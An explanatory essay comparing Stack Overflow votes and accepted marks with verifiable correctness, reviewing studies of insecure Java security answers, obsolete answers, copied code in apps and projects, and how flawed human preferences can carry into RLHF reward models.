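# When crowd approval and verifiable correctness disagree on technical answers

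## What do votes and tests each say about a technical answer?

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and answers and vote on the answers. A typical question concerns a Java program that fails to open an encrypted connection because it cannot confirm the server's certificate, the digital document that shows who runs the server. Someone replies with a few lines of code that make the program accept every certificate. The error disappears, and readers with the same problem vote the answer up. But the program will now send its passwords to anyone on the network who poses as the server.

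*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes an example of this kind of code, and the insecure answers in its sample of Java security posts averaged 14 more upvotes than downvotes. Upvotes are a form of approval, which means any favourable human judgement of an answer, including an accepted mark, a preference between two outputs, or a decision to merge code into a project. An answer is verifiably correct when a verifier, a procedure that does not depend on opinion, can confirm that it is right. Tests, security rules and proof checkers are all verifiers. The certificate code contains a silent defect, an error that leaves the visible checks passing, so it can win approval even from people who checked whether it ran.

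In most fields, we can only compare one opinion with another. Answers in programming and mathematics can often be verified, so we can count how often the crowd approves a wrong one.

### How Stack Overflow collects approval

Readers on Stack Overflow vote answers up or down, and each answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A score of 14 can mean 14 upvotes and no downvotes, or 40 upvotes and 26 downvotes. Separately, the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted, which puts a tick next to it. The site's staff wrote in *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) that voting should bring good content to the top and send "wrong or incorrect content" to the bottom.

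Users gain the right to vote through reputation, a running total of points, without having to show that an answer passes a test. Stack Overflow describes reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you", as quoted in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021). Under the rules Fischer and colleagues recorded in 2019, a new user starts with one point and needs 15 to vote up and 125 to vote down. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points and acceptance earns 15, according to *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), so one accepted answer lets a newcomer vote up. Points count across the whole site, so someone who earned them by fixing web page layouts can vote on encryption. At 20,000 points a user becomes "trusted" and can edit or delete other people's posts.

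Besides assessing posts, votes rank content in the site's search and display and reward the author (an upvote on a question now brings 10 points, up from 5 under the older rules), as Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Question!*. The reward encourages participation even when it has nothing to do with merit. In 2022 Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 users, most of them in an untreated control group. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the upvoted users had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the control group. This effect is useful to a site that relies on volunteers, but it is also a reason to be careful about treating a vote as a considered judgment. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe fraudulent votes from voting rings, groups of users who upvote one another's posts. Stack Overflow had taken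 reputation away from roughly 60–80% of the users flagged by the two algorithms they wrote to find suspicious accounts.

Stack Overflow used to show the accepted answer first, whatever its score. In September 2021, it began sorting answers by score alone. The accepted answer can score much lower than another answer to the same question. The site awards a "Populist" badge to anyone whose answer scores highest and has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. Twenty-one people earned the badge in February 2026, and Stack Overflow (2026) said in its March bulletin that some of their answers replace outdated solutions.

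Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Those counts leave out readers, and the archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, of more than 30,000 developers surveyed, 64% visit less for simple questions, while 16% visit more to check the sources behind AI answers. A good part of the archive's influence now comes through AI systems. Wachs and colleagues note that the Stack Exchange sites supply about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia, by weight, to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text for language models. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community says that the site's "human-validated"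 content helps to train and improve models. That validation comes largely from the votes and ticks just described.

### What a verifier can check, and what it can miss

Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% of 14,304 survey respondents trust the output of AI tools when they can easily verify it. Verification can range from a glance at the screen to a formal proof. In the same survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important that an AI answer cite its sources. Citations are a weaker safeguard than they sound, because the cited source can be a popular answer with the certificate flaw.

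The weakest check is to run the code once, which shows that it works on one machine, with one input and one version of each library. The certificate code passes this check because the program connects, which is all the asker wanted to see.

A test suite is a collection of automatic checks, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. It can cover hundreds of cases and be rerun after every change, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of. A suite for the Java program would catch the flaw if it included a server with a forged certificate and required the connection to fail. Programmers more often test that valid uses work, and the insecure version would pass a suite of such tests.

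In a rule-based security check, a person or a scanning program compares the code with a list of known mistakes. Fischer and colleagues checked 8,690 snippets by hand against such a list. A snippet counted as insecure if it trusted all certificates, used the old DES cipher, created an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits, or met any of a couple of dozen similar criteria. If it used a security library and met none of them, it counted as secure. "Secure" here means free of the listed mistakes, and the list can become outdated. Theirs accepted version 1.1 of TLS, the protocol behind encrypted web connections, which the internet's standards body deprecated in 2021.

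A verdict also applies only to the version of the code that was examined. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes a snippet from January 2013 that failed to release a file handle in two places and leaked memory in a third. An earlier team correctly labelled the December 2018 version insecure, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of the three faults. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six published studies of Stack Overflow code on newer data, and the results of four differed significantly. The two studies that held up both concerned the misuse of cryptography in Java, which Jallow and Bugiel suspect is too specialised for casual readers to fix.

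Unlike a list, an expert without a time limit can ask what the program is for, notice that it sends passwords, and object to code that breaks no written rule. Experts still overlook things, especially how distant parts of a large program affect one another, and they sometimes disagree. Their verdict is also the closest of the five to opinion, and it counts as verification only when they can give reasons that someone else can check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

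The strongest verifier is a machine-checked proof. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts an argument only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and a proof about a piece of software can cover all possible inputs. But the checker cannot detect that someone chose the wrong statement to prove. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that theorem. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

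The order from weakest to strongest is only rough, because these procedures check different things. The security list finds the certificate flaw that an ordinary test suite misses, but it would not detect that a program computes the wrong tax. So when a study labels answers as right or wrong, its ground truth (the label that the researchers treat as correct) misses whatever the procedure that produced it cannot detect, and verifiers also make errors.

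### True and false approval

Once a verifier has labelled a set of answers, one can lay the labels against what the judges did. Take an invented set of 100 answers, of which 60 are correct:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Rejected | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judges approve 54 of the 60 correct answers, a true approval rate of 90%, and 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 40%. Approval is informative because these rates differ. If the judges also approved 90% of the wrong answers, their approval would not be evidence of correctness, however confident they felt.

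A single accuracy figure does not show how often judges approve wrong answers. The judges in the table assessed 78 of 100 answers correctly. A judge who approved everything without reading would assess 60 correctly, but would have a false approval rate of 100%.

The false approval rate is also easy to confuse with the share of approved answers that are wrong, which in the table is 16 of 70, or about 23%. That share depends on the set of answers as well as the judges. If the same judges rated a set with 10 correct answers and 90 wrong ones at the same two rates, they would approve 9 of the correct answers and 36 of the wrong ones. Then 80% of the approved answers would be wrong, though the judges would be no worse than before. If *p* is the share of correct answers in the set, *T* the true approval rate and *F* the false approval rate, the share of approved answers that are correct is *pT*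 / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). A reader who sees only the approved answers can't infer much about how many are correct without knowing something about *p*.

Real votes are harder to fit into the table. A score of zero may mean that opinion split evenly or that nobody voted, and a researcher has to choose the score at which an answer counts as approved, such as 1 or 10. Raising this threshold can only lower both rates or leave them unchanged, because it never adds approved answers of either kind. Two studies with different thresholds can therefore report different false approval rates for the same crowd.

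### "It worked for me", "it is correct", "I prefer it"

The site does not record why people vote. The accepted mark is the nearest thing to a record that an answer worked, and the asker is in the best position to report that, though only for one machine on one day. When Stack Exchange announced that it would stop pinning accepted answers, its users argued about how far to trust the asker's choice. One said that the asker has a reason to try the solution, whereas other people often "upvote an answer that just looks convincing". Another thought the asker "the least qualified to know" which answer is best. The asker knows better than anyone whether the error message has gone, but may well be the person least able to judge whether the fix is sound, because they didn't know enough to solve the problem themselves.

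Calling an answer correct means claiming that it works in every situation it is meant for, including those in which an attacker is present. Researchers have often treated the asker's accepted mark as evidence of this. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of voting on the Stack Exchange sites, casts doubt on that practice because askers seemed to rely more than voters on shortcuts such as an answer's position on the page. It suggests that highly voted answers might be a better standard. They may be, but using them still means judging correctness by approval.

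Readers can prefer one answer to another for reasons that have little to do with correctness. They like answers that are short, clear and easy to paste. Questions that ask for opinions or recommendations have no single right answer, so readers can only say which answer they prefer. Every Stack Overflow user has been able to ask such questions since February 2026.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences a checking procedure could account for in seven fields, including coding and mathematics. They kept Stack Overflow's accepted answers, votes and bounties (reputation that a user puts up to attract a good answer) as separate labels. Then they compared three ways of predicting what people favour. The first used only measurements that a program can make, such as how many tests a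 code change repairs. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third also learned from the texts themselves. In software engineering the third outperformed the second by 8% to 28%, depending on the task, so the measurements and written criteria seem to miss part of what programmers reward. Spangher and colleagues avoid claiming that this remainder is tacit expertise. Their "verifiable" part also differs from verifiable correctness, because it includes surface features such as the length of a text, which a program can measure exactly but which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

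### From votes to reward models

The training of AI systems draws on the same mixture of judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from a language model and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a number. In the usual set-up, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two numbers, so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its outputs get higher numbers. The reward model is trained only on people's choices, not on their reasons. If people tend to prefer the code that accepts every certificate, because it is short and the error goes away, the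 reward model will rate such code highly and training will make the language model write more of it. A mistaken preference in RLHF can affect every answer that the finished system gives to a similar question, whereas a mistaken vote on Stack Overflow misleads only the readers of one page. Where a verifier exists, developers can use it instead of human judges, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but if the verifier is an ordinary test suite, the certificate code still gets the full reward.

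## How often are popular programming answers insecure, and can votes tell them apart?

In 2019, Fischer and colleagues tried to find out whether insecure code, like the code that accepts every certificate, is rare on the site. They counted insecure answers about Java, whose security libraries programmers are known to misuse. Of the 1,429 answers in their final sample, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. They then checked whether readers could have identified those answers by their scores, accepted marks or authors' reputations.

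### How they chose and labelled the answers

Stack Overflow held more than 40 million posts, so the researchers started with answers to questions that had any of 93 tags, such as "java", "android" or "ssl". A program called Baker then picked out the code snippets that used a security library. This is difficult because people often leave out the lines that show which library a name belongs to. The search produced 25,855 snippets, which was still too many to read.

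The sample consisted of the 8,690 snippets that a duplicate-code detector matched to at least one near-copy elsewhere on the site. Readers are more likely to come across code that appears several times, and the posts in the sample tended to have more views than those left out. But the sample excluded one-off answers, such as a specialist's reply to an unusual question, so the 45% applies only to repeated code.

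In the hand check, the researchers found that 5,569 of the snippets had nothing to do with security. They labelled 1,802 of the rest secure and 1,319 insecure. They counted an answer as insecure if it had any insecure snippets, and as secure if it had at least one secure snippet and no insecure ones.

The share of insecure answers varied widely by topic. Among answers about encrypted connections (SSL/TLS), 355 of 505 (70%) were insecure, compared with about a third of answers on other topics. The share was 46% for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, and 6% for asymmetric encryption, which uses a public and a private key.

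The largest group of insecure copies had 32 answers with code like the certificate example. Askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer included a warning not to use the code in a real product, six had a comment about the flaw, and the other 25 had no indication of a problem.

Insecure code can also look almost identical to secure code. Forty families of near-copies contained both secure and insecure versions. The researchers examined ten of them and found that the versions differed only in the settings they passed to the library. In one case, the same author, who had a reputation of 27,700, had posted both versions. One used an encryption mode called CFB, and the other used ECB, which leaves patterns in the data visible. The askers had requested different modes, and the author didn't mention that ECB was unsafe, so voters would have had to know that already to tell which version was secure.

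### What the scores show

The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. A few very popular posts can produce a gap like this on their own, so the gap alone does not show that the crowd prefers insecure code. Suppose that ten secure answers all score 5, nine insecure answers score 4, and a tenth insecure answer scores 104. The means are the same as in the study, yet the secure answer has the higher score in 90 of the 100 possible pairs of one secure and one insecure answer.

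Fischer and colleagues therefore also used the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are. The p-value for scores was 0.97, meaning that if security and score were unrelated, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 97% of the time.

They measured the size of the differences with Cliff's delta. Take one insecure answer and one secure answer at random, and call their scores *X* and *Y*. Then

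δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*).

Delta (δ) is 1 if every insecure answer outscores every secure one, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if each kind outscores the other equally often. In the invented example, it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chance that a randomly chosen insecure answer outscores a randomly chosen secure one, with ties counted as half a win, is (1 + δ) / 2. The researchers followed a convention that treats delta as negligible if its absolute value is below 0.147 and large if it is 0.474 or more.

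| | Secure answers, mean | Insecure answers, mean | p-value | Size of delta | Chance that the insecure answer is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 | not reported | about 50% |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Author's reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| Views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 | 0.10 | 55% |

The p-value for views is tiny, but with more than a thousand answers even a slight difference becomes statistically significant. Given one secure and one insecure answer, someone who guessed that the one with more views was insecure would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

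The researchers gave no delta for scores because the test found no significant difference, but we can estimate it. With 785 secure and 644 insecure answers, chance alone would typically move delta about 0.03 away from zero. A p-value of 0.97 means that delta was only about 0.001 away. Allowing for sampling error, the probability that an insecure answer outscores a secure one is between 47% and 53%, so votes carry almost no information in either direction about whether the code is secure.

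Answers about random numbers look like an exception. The insecure ones had a mean score of 21 and the secure ones a mean of 1, with a delta of 0.58, which means the insecure answer would score higher in 79% of insecure-secure pairs. But this topic made up only 2% of the sample, about 30 answers, and its p-value for scores was 0.04. With five topics tested separately, one result like that is not very surprising by chance.

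The mean scores and view counts still help show what people read. Multiplying them by the number of answers shows that the insecure 45% received about 70% of the sample's net upvotes, and that their pages received about 62% of the views. Some of those pages also contained secure answers, so we can't say that 62% of readers took away insecure code. But a few insecure answers were extremely popular, and a typical reader was more likely to land on a page with an insecure answer than the 45% suggests.

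### Accepted marks and reputation

If we treat the security labels as ground truth, askers had accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (a true approval rate of 38%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (a false approval rate of 37%). Knowing that an answer from this sample was accepted lowers the chance that it is insecure from 45.1% to 44.6%.

Reputation was a slightly better guide to security than votes. Trusted users (20,000 points or more) wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34%) were insecure. For everyone else the figure works out at 47%. Fischer and colleagues present the 34% as a failure of the reputation system, and it does show that answers from trusted users were not reliably safe, but the gap between the two groups is larger than any they found for scores or accepted marks. The gap is also uncertain, because another passage of their paper counts 26 insecure answers out of 72,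 and because trusted users may have answered fewer questions about SSL/TLS. In that category, users who wrote insecure answers had a slightly higher mean reputation than those who wrote secure ones, though the difference was not significant.

### What the comparison cannot settle

The study compared answers to different questions, but readers usually choose between answers to the same one. Scores depend heavily on how many people have the problem. Thousands of programmers run into certificate errors, so a poor answer about them can easily outscore an excellent answer about something obscure. Votes might be more useful when secure and insecure answers appear on the same page, but the study does not report how often the secure one wins. Comparing answers within one topic comes a little closer to the reader's choice. For SSL/TLS, the mean score was 18 for insecure answers and 7 for secure ones,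 and the difference was again not significant (p = 0.24).

The insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had longer to gather votes. This would have raised their scores, and a comparison of answers of equal age might favour the secure ones by a small margin, though the age difference was negligible (delta = 0.07). Obsolescence is a separate problem, since some of the older answers followed accepted practice when they were written.

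The third difficulty is that breaking a rule does not always create a hole that an attacker can use. The certificate code is among the more dangerous cases. Fischer and colleagues mention attacks on well-known apps containing insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, in which attackers stole passwords and credit card numbers. Other rules are more debatable, and the choice of rules can greatly change the result. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024), Firouzi and Ghafari examined 400 posts about symmetric encryption in Java and found that 327 (82%) broke at least one of 13 rules. The 2019 figure for the same topic was 46%. The gap is partly because Firouzi and Ghafari counted faults in the question as well as in the accepted answer, and counted every use of CBC, a common encryption mode that the 2019 list allowed for this kind of encryption.

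Debatable labels affect both the estimated share of insecure answers and the test of whether votes can identify them. If many of the answers labeled "insecure" were harmless in practice, the two groups would differ less in actual risk, and votes that did track real danger would look less informative than they were. The study shows that votes can't separate code that breaks these rules from code that doesn't. It is weaker evidence about whether votes can identify the most dangerous code, because it did not rank the violations by severity.

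### Copies in Android apps

An insecure answer does little harm if nobody uses it. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for code from the site. They labelled 1,360 snippets from answers by hand and judged 31% of them insecure. They then used the labelled snippets to train a program that classified code by the words and symbols it contained. In its best test run, the program caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. The researchers also applied it to code from questions, which brought the number of insecure snippets to 1,161.

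Apps reach users in compiled form, so the researchers could not search for the text of a snippet. They converted the snippets and the apps into graphs that show how data passes from one instruction to the next, and looked for close matches. A match also had to contain the same fixed values, such as the name of a cipher, and the same calls to security libraries.

They found an insecure snippet in 196,403 apps, or 15%. Only 73,839 apps contained a secure snippet that actually concerned security. However, most of the apps with insecure code contained the same snippet, a version of the code that trusts every certificate, which appeared in 180,388 apps. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, about 3.4%.

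That one snippet is also the hardest to trace. It consists of three methods that Java requires, all empty or nearly empty, so Fischer and colleagues had to identify it by the methods' names. Two programmers who had never visited Stack Overflow could write the same code. The researchers acknowledge that their technique can't prove where a piece of code came from.

Some of this code may also have been in an app before it was on Stack Overflow, because people who ask questions often paste in code they have already written. Among apps with an insecure SSL/TLS snippet, 182,659 contained code that matched a question and only 22,040 contained code that matched an answer. The 15% is therefore a good estimate of how many apps contained code like this, but probably too high as an estimate of how many developers copied it from Stack Overflow.

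In this earlier study, secure answers had a slightly higher mean score than insecure ones (4.8 versus 4.4), the reverse of the 2019 result. The study reports no significance test for the difference. We would expect a small reversal like this if scores had little to do with security. Warnings didn't seem to hold votes down either, since insecure answers with a security warning in the comments averaged 15.5, while those without one averaged 6.2. Both figures are above the overall mean of 4.4 for insecure answers, so they presumably come from a smaller set. The answers with warnings also had more views, and a page with more visitors is likely to collect more votes and more warnings.

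### Python and C++

The 45% covers only answers that used a security library, so it is not the share of all Stack Overflow answers that are insecure. In *Snakes in Paradise?*, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) searched a broader sample for text that matched known insecure patterns. Their sample was 44,966 answers to questions that Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had linked to. They found at least one such pattern in 7.1% of the answers. The most common was code injection, which lets an outsider make a program run their text as part of its own code.

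Accepted answers were slightly more likely than others to contain an insecure pattern. According to *Snakes in Paradise?*, 9.8% of the 7,444 accepted answers contained one, which implies a rate of about 6.6% for the others. Accepted answers may contain more code, which could explain the difference by giving the text search more to match. A text search also can't determine whether a risky command ever receives input from an outsider.

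*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) used human reviewers to check code from 1,325 answers that GitHub projects had linked to. They found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 of the answers, about 5%. The abstract compares the 99 with a total of 72,483 snippets, but most of those were duplicates, and the reviewers read only one from each of 2,056 groups. The comparison therefore makes the problem look about thirty times smaller than it was.

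The answers had a mean score above 82, so they were some of the most popular on the site. One of them had a function to generate a random string of letters and digits. The function was meant to choose from 62 characters, but it also counted the invisible marker that ends a piece of text in C++, so each choice had a 1 in 63 chance of being that marker. A 20-character string would be too short about a quarter of the time. Someone who tried the function once or twice could easily miss the error and upvote the answer. Verdi and colleagues show that popular answers can be flawed, but they do not compare the scores of vulnerable and sound answers, so we cannot tell from their study whether votes help distinguish the two.

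The study also shows how hard it is to establish whether code is secure. The three main reviewers had all taken a graduate course in secure programming, yet their agreement before discussion was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A larger group then settled the disputed cases by majority vote, so opinion played some part in the final labels. The researchers also sent 174 reports of flaws to projects that had reused the code, and received 15 replies. None of the developers who replied disputed the flaw, but eight left the code unchanged because, they said, their software would not be exposed online. That may be true of their own projects, but someone else could later reuse the same code in a program that is exposed.

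### Do the results hold on newer data?

Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies, and the 2017 Android study was one of the two whose findings held up. They did not repeat the 2019 study of scores and accepted marks.

The two Java results held in a narrow sense. The original classifier was unavailable to label new answers, so Jallow and Bugiel checked whether anyone had fixed the old ones. Of the 2,370 snippets they could trace from the Android study, 687 had been insecure in 2016, and users had fixed nine of those by September 2023. This is good evidence that insecure cryptography stays on the site once posted. We can't infer from it whether newer answers are better, and users had added 24,767 answers with related tags since 2016, nearly doubling the total.

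The results of the other four changed, but not all in the same direction. For Python, the share of accepted answers with an insecure pattern fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. For C and C++, the number of snippets with a detectable weakness rose from 11,748 to 30,254, much faster than the total number of snippets. Some of that rise is probably because Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanner and had to change how they identified C++ code. The JavaScript study mostly concerned style, such as missing semicolons, so it has little bearing on security.

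The findings about approval changed less than the rates did. In the repeated Python study, users with high and low reputations were still about equally likely to post insecure code. Jallow and Bugiel also reran a tool by Hong and colleagues that flags insecure C, C++ and Android posts from their edit histories. The tool flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others in the original study, and 7.72% and 6.61% on newer data, so acceptance again made little difference. This second result deserves little weight because only 11% of the flagged posts in a sample that Jallow and Bugiel checked by hand were insecure.

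None of the six repeats compared the scores of secure and insecure answers. The finding that votes carry almost no information about security therefore still rests mainly on Java answers posted between 2008 and 2017.

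## What happens to votes when an answer goes out of date?

An answer's score counts all votes equally regardless of age, so an upvote from 2012 counts as much as one from today, even though the voter was judging the answer against 2012 software. When a new version of a library removes a function, every answer that relies on that function stops working for people who upgrade, but the answers keep their scores.

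Suppose a hypothetical answer has 200 upvotes on the day it becomes obsolete, and someone posts a working replacement that same day. Each month afterward, the replacement gets four upvotes and the old answer gets one, with no downvotes on either. After *t* months the old answer has 200 + *t* votes and the replacement has 4*t*, so the replacement moves ahead once 3*t* exceeds 200. This happens in month 67, when the scores are 268 and 267. A page sorted by score therefore shows the obsolete answer first for more than five and a half years, even though voters prefer the replacement by four to one throughout.

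The wait depends on how many people vote as well as on which answer they prefer. If half as many people voted, the replacement would gain 2 votes a month and the old answer 0.5, and the replacement would need 134 months to take the lead. If voting has fallen about as much as the number of new questions, the order of answers on many old pages may be close to permanent. At the original voting rates, if two readers a month also voted the old answer down, the replacement would lead in month 41. But voting down takes more reputation than voting up, and people who upvoted the old answer years ago can't take their votes back unless somebody edits it.

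### How researchers found obsolete answers

Stack Overflow had no label for obsolete answers, so for *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched comments for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded an answer if the same word appeared in the question or in any of its answers, because the whole discussion might then be about an obsolete product. This left 52,177 answers from data published in August 2017. They checked 669 by hand against documentation and found that 167 were not obsolete, in some cases because the commenter had only asked whether the answer was out of date. They then drew more answers until they had 669 obsolete ones to study in detail.

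Changes to third-party libraries (code that other people maintain) accounted for 31.7% of the real cases, and changes to the programming language for 30.9%. Another 15.5% had dead links or other lost references, and 12.9% described old versions of tools.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, was the worst affected technology, with commenters calling 0.36% of its answers obsolete. The rate was 0.34% for Ajax, a technique for updating part of a web page, and 0.32% each for Android and Objective-C, a language for iPhone apps. These percentages are tiny because they include only answers that drew a complaint in one of four wordings. The rate for the whole site was about 0.23%, so even the node.js rate was only about 1.6 times the average.

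Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that did not rely on comments, and its results suggest how much the search missed. They found 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Half of these answers (10,793) cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of them. Some of the answers left unchanged may still be right, since a new RFC often keeps most of the old rules.

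### Never right, or no longer right

Of the 52,177 answers, 58.4% were called obsolete within 24 hours of posting. Software seldom changes that fast, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these answers were probably obsolete when posted. One answer recommended a C# component called SoapFormatter, and three minutes later a commenter called it obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter. Microsoft has since withdrawn BinaryFormatter too, because attackers could use it to run their own code. Wilson (2022), who reviewed the study under the same title, had expected few obsolete answers to be updated but was surprised that so many were out of date from the start.

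The 58.4% figure is uncertain because about a quarter of the 52,177 answers were not obsolete at all. Depending on how many of those were counted in the 58.4%, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 78%. A larger problem is that people mostly comment on new answers. In a second study, *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that more than half of all comments on answers appear within a day of the answer. A search through comments will therefore find many faults that readers noticed on the first day, but miss many answers that became obsolete years later, when few people were watching. The 58.4% describes the answers that drew complaints, and does not show that most of the site's obsolete answers were already obsolete when posted.

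Whether an answer was wrong when posted or went out of date later matters when measuring false approval. If an answer used a function that no longer existed when it was posted, its upvotes were mistakes from the start. But if the function was removed five years later, the early voters were right. A researcher who tests that answer on today's software and counts their votes as false approvals will make the crowd look worse than it was. A fairer test would use the software that was current when each person voted.

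Many obsolete answers also still work. Developers often "deprecate" a function, or advise against using it, long before they remove it. Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8% of their hand-checked cases as "legacy" answers, which people could still use even though better ones existed. Programmers who maintain old systems may need these answers, which is a good reason for the site not to delete them.

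### Comments as a correction

Comments on obsolete answers were often informative. In the hand-checked cases, 78.6% of the complaints about obsolescence came with evidence, such as a version number or a link, and in 44.8% of cases a comment supplied an updated solution. The complaint was the top-ranked comment 73.5% of the time, so a reader who looked just below the answer would usually have seen it.

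Users updated only 20.5% of the answers and added a new one to deal with the problem in 6.3% of cases. When they acted, they took 118 days on average. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers in the larger set, and Zhang and colleagues found no asker who moved the accepted mark to another answer after the complaint.

Nobody has much incentive to flag or update outdated answers. Comments earn no reputation, and the site's guidelines describe them as temporary "Post-It" notes and advise against using them to suggest corrections. Only 24.3% of the complaints came from the person who wrote the answer, who may have stopped using the technology long ago. When a commenter asked one author to update an answer, the author told the commenter to do it, adding, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time".

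In *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, researchers classified a random sample of 3,000 comments of every kind. They found that 75.6% contained useful information, but that users rarely worked it back into the answers. In one example, a comment pointing out a flaw in an accepted answer had a score of 1,135, while the answer had 376. Upvotes on a comment do not lower the answer's score, so the answer kept its rank and its tick. Corrections can also be hard to find because the page shows only a few comments by default. Under one answer, it hid 23 of the 28 comments.

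### Copies that nobody updates

Even a prominent comment doesn't help someone who copied the code before the comment appeared. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) searched for copied code in 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They started with 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript, each with at least ten lines and at least one edit. They used code-matching programs to compare all versions of the snippets with the projects' files.

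The same code often appeared in several posts, so the researchers used a series of rules to choose the most likely source. They tested the rules on 315 pieces of code whose files credited a Stack Overflow post, and the rules picked the credited post 304 times. One rule was to prefer the post with the higher score. That is a sensible guess about what people copy, but it means we can't use the study to learn whether high scores lead to more copying.

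Of the 4,755 snippet versions found in projects, 2,405 (51%) were outdated, meaning someone had later edited the snippet on Stack Overflow. The outdated versions appeared in 22,735 files across 2,109 projects. Jallow and colleagues found no sign that any project had adopted a later version. The outdated share would be lower for copied code in general, because the study excluded snippets that nobody had edited.

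Most of the edits were unrelated to security. The researchers read the candidates and found 26 posts with a fix for a bug or vulnerability that copies elsewhere still lacked. Those copies were in 43 projects, of which 38 lacked a security fix and five lacked only ordinary bug fixes. The projects were popular, and other programmers had copied each one more than a thousand times on average.

One answer from 2009 contained code for handling XML, a common data format. An edit in 2011 produced the version that contributors added to Apache Lucene-Solr, a well-known search project, in January 2012. That version had a flaw that could let an attacker read confidential data. A commenter pointed this out almost ten years after the edit, and a corrected version followed in March 2021. The flaw had been there for the whole decade, so the answer had not gone out of date as it would have if a function it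 used had been removed. Anyone who upvoted it in that time approved insecure code with no warning on the page.

Jallow and colleagues could date a warning comment in 29 cases of copied code. In 17 of them, the warning came after the copying, by an average of 1,060 days, or nearly three years. That average is rough because there were so few cases, and its margin of error was 506 days either way. The waits ranged from 20 days to nine years, with a median of 815 days. The true average could well be longer, since it leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed yet. In the other 12 cases, the warning had already been on the page for an average of 495 days when the code entered the project.

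The projects responded quickly once someone told them about the problem directly. Of the 43 projects, 33 fixed it, a far better result than Verdi and colleagues had with their reports about C++ code. Most of these developers seem to have been willing to fix the code but unaware of the flaw. Some may never have looked at Stack Overflow, because only 13 of the 43 credited it and the others could have found the same code elsewhere.

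### What Stack Overflow has changed

Stack Overflow began a project on outdated answers in 2021. Stack Overflow's *The Loop our community public platform roadmap for Q2 2021* (2021) included a plan to let users flag an answer as outdated. Under the Q3 2021 roadmap, the site would also test whether to stop pinning the accepted answer to the top and look into a "Trending" sort order that gives recent votes more weight.

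The first idea became the rule in September 2021. If the old answer in this section's opening example also had the accepted mark, the earlier rule would have kept it on top until the asker moved the mark, which might well never happen. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (Matthews, 2014) found that an answer's timing strongly predicts whether the asker accepts it, so a late replacement has little chance of getting the mark. Without the pin, the replacement reaches the top after 67 months. Stack Exchange said that its research supported the change but gave no figures in the announcement. It let its other sites decide, and several, including Code Review and Super User, kept the pin.

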